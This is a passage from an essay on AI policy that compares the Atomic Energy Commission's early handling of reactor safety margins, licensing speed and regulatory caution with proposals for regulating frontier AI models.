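The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, complained in July 2026 that nobody knew what had made new models from Anthropic and OpenAI too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. The complaint applies to any safety margin chosen without a theory of the risk. If nobody can calculate the risk, a regulator has no basis for requiring six months of testing rather than six weeks.

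The AEC's margins were partly arbitrary too. Teller's committee never explained why Hanford needed exactly five miles, and the ACRS chairman called the rule on distance from large towns "unprovable". But the AEC published the assumptions behind its dose calculation, so Oak Ridge could find an error and get it corrected. A margin based on judgment need not be a whim if the regulator explains it, applies it to every company and revises it when someone finds an error.

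*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that an AI regulator could begin by requiring companies to follow broad principles and supervising them closely, then write more specific rules as knowledge improves. The paper assumes that companies are best placed to invent safety practices but that their incentives don't align with the public interest, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. The AEC followed a similar path from individual judgments to general criteria. The danger is that a principle such as "safe and secure" gives a company little idea of what the regulator will accept, which was the Cato Institute's complaint. Publishing the reasons for each decision would help, because later applicants could see how the regulator had interpreted the principle.

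The objection still has more force for AI than for reactors, because physics limited how wrong the AEC could be. A reactor that released all of its fission products would put about six times as much radioactivity into the building as the 1962 calculation assumed, and engineers could estimate what would happen if the building then failed. Nobody can set a similar limit on how far the harm from a frontier model could exceed its developer's worst case.

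### Whether caution would stop a useful technology

The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) makes a typical economic objection. It favors giving more money instead to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models in partnership with companies, and notes that the major developers have generally accepted such testing. But voluntary testing doesn't settle what happens when the testers find a serious problem and the company disagrees.

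Nuclear power seems to be a good example of excessive caution. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* says that an application for a new American reactor accumulates $50 million to $100 million in regulatory fees and takes six years on average to review. If capital costs 7 percent a year, each extra year adds about $700 million to a $10 billion project, which is much more than the fees. A six-year review would make no sense for an AI model, which might be obsolete before the review ended.

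The early method was much faster. The AEC granted the Fermi permit about seven months after the company applied, and later licensed large reactors in growing numbers. Benson (2022), in *Uranium Triangle*, measured the regulatory burden on the industry and found that new requirements multiplied and licensing times began to rise around 1970. By then the AEC had used postulated accidents and pessimistic assumptions for about twenty years, so these methods did not stop the industry by themselves. However, some of the early speed came from leaving safety questions open, and companies later had to change plants that they had already designed or built as a result.

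A regulator may also become too cautious. The Breakthrough Institute's *Advanced Nuclear is Good for the World* argues that safety agencies want above all to stay out of trouble. Officials may be blamed for an accident at a plant they approved, but few people notice the benefits lost when they reject one. This bias is real, though the AEC, which wanted the nuclear industry to succeed, often had the opposite one. Congress tried to reduce excessive caution with the ADVANCE Act of 2024. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear power's new rule book* (2026), the law expanded the NRC's mission beyond public health and safety, so licensing must now also be "efficient".

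Delay would affect AI companies differently than it affected utilities. A data center can run other models during a review, whereas a half-built reactor has no other use. Developers can also correct a released model far more cheaply than utilities can rebuild a containment building, as long as they still control every copy. But developers fear losing ground to competitors, including foreign ones. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) describes regulating how people use AI within a country as broadly feasible, but identifies structural limits on regulating the development of more capable systems at the global frontier. Hanford is the closest reactor case to this competitive pressure, since the government's need for plutonium outweighed its advisers' doubts.

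*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes a compromise in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but build up their ability to regulate well if it proves necessary. This would cost companies little, and a regulator without expert staff could not judge a safety case anyway. The approach depends on starting early on the work that takes longest. The first nuclear test of emergency cooling in Idaho took place about seven years late, when dozens of plants already relied on that equipment.
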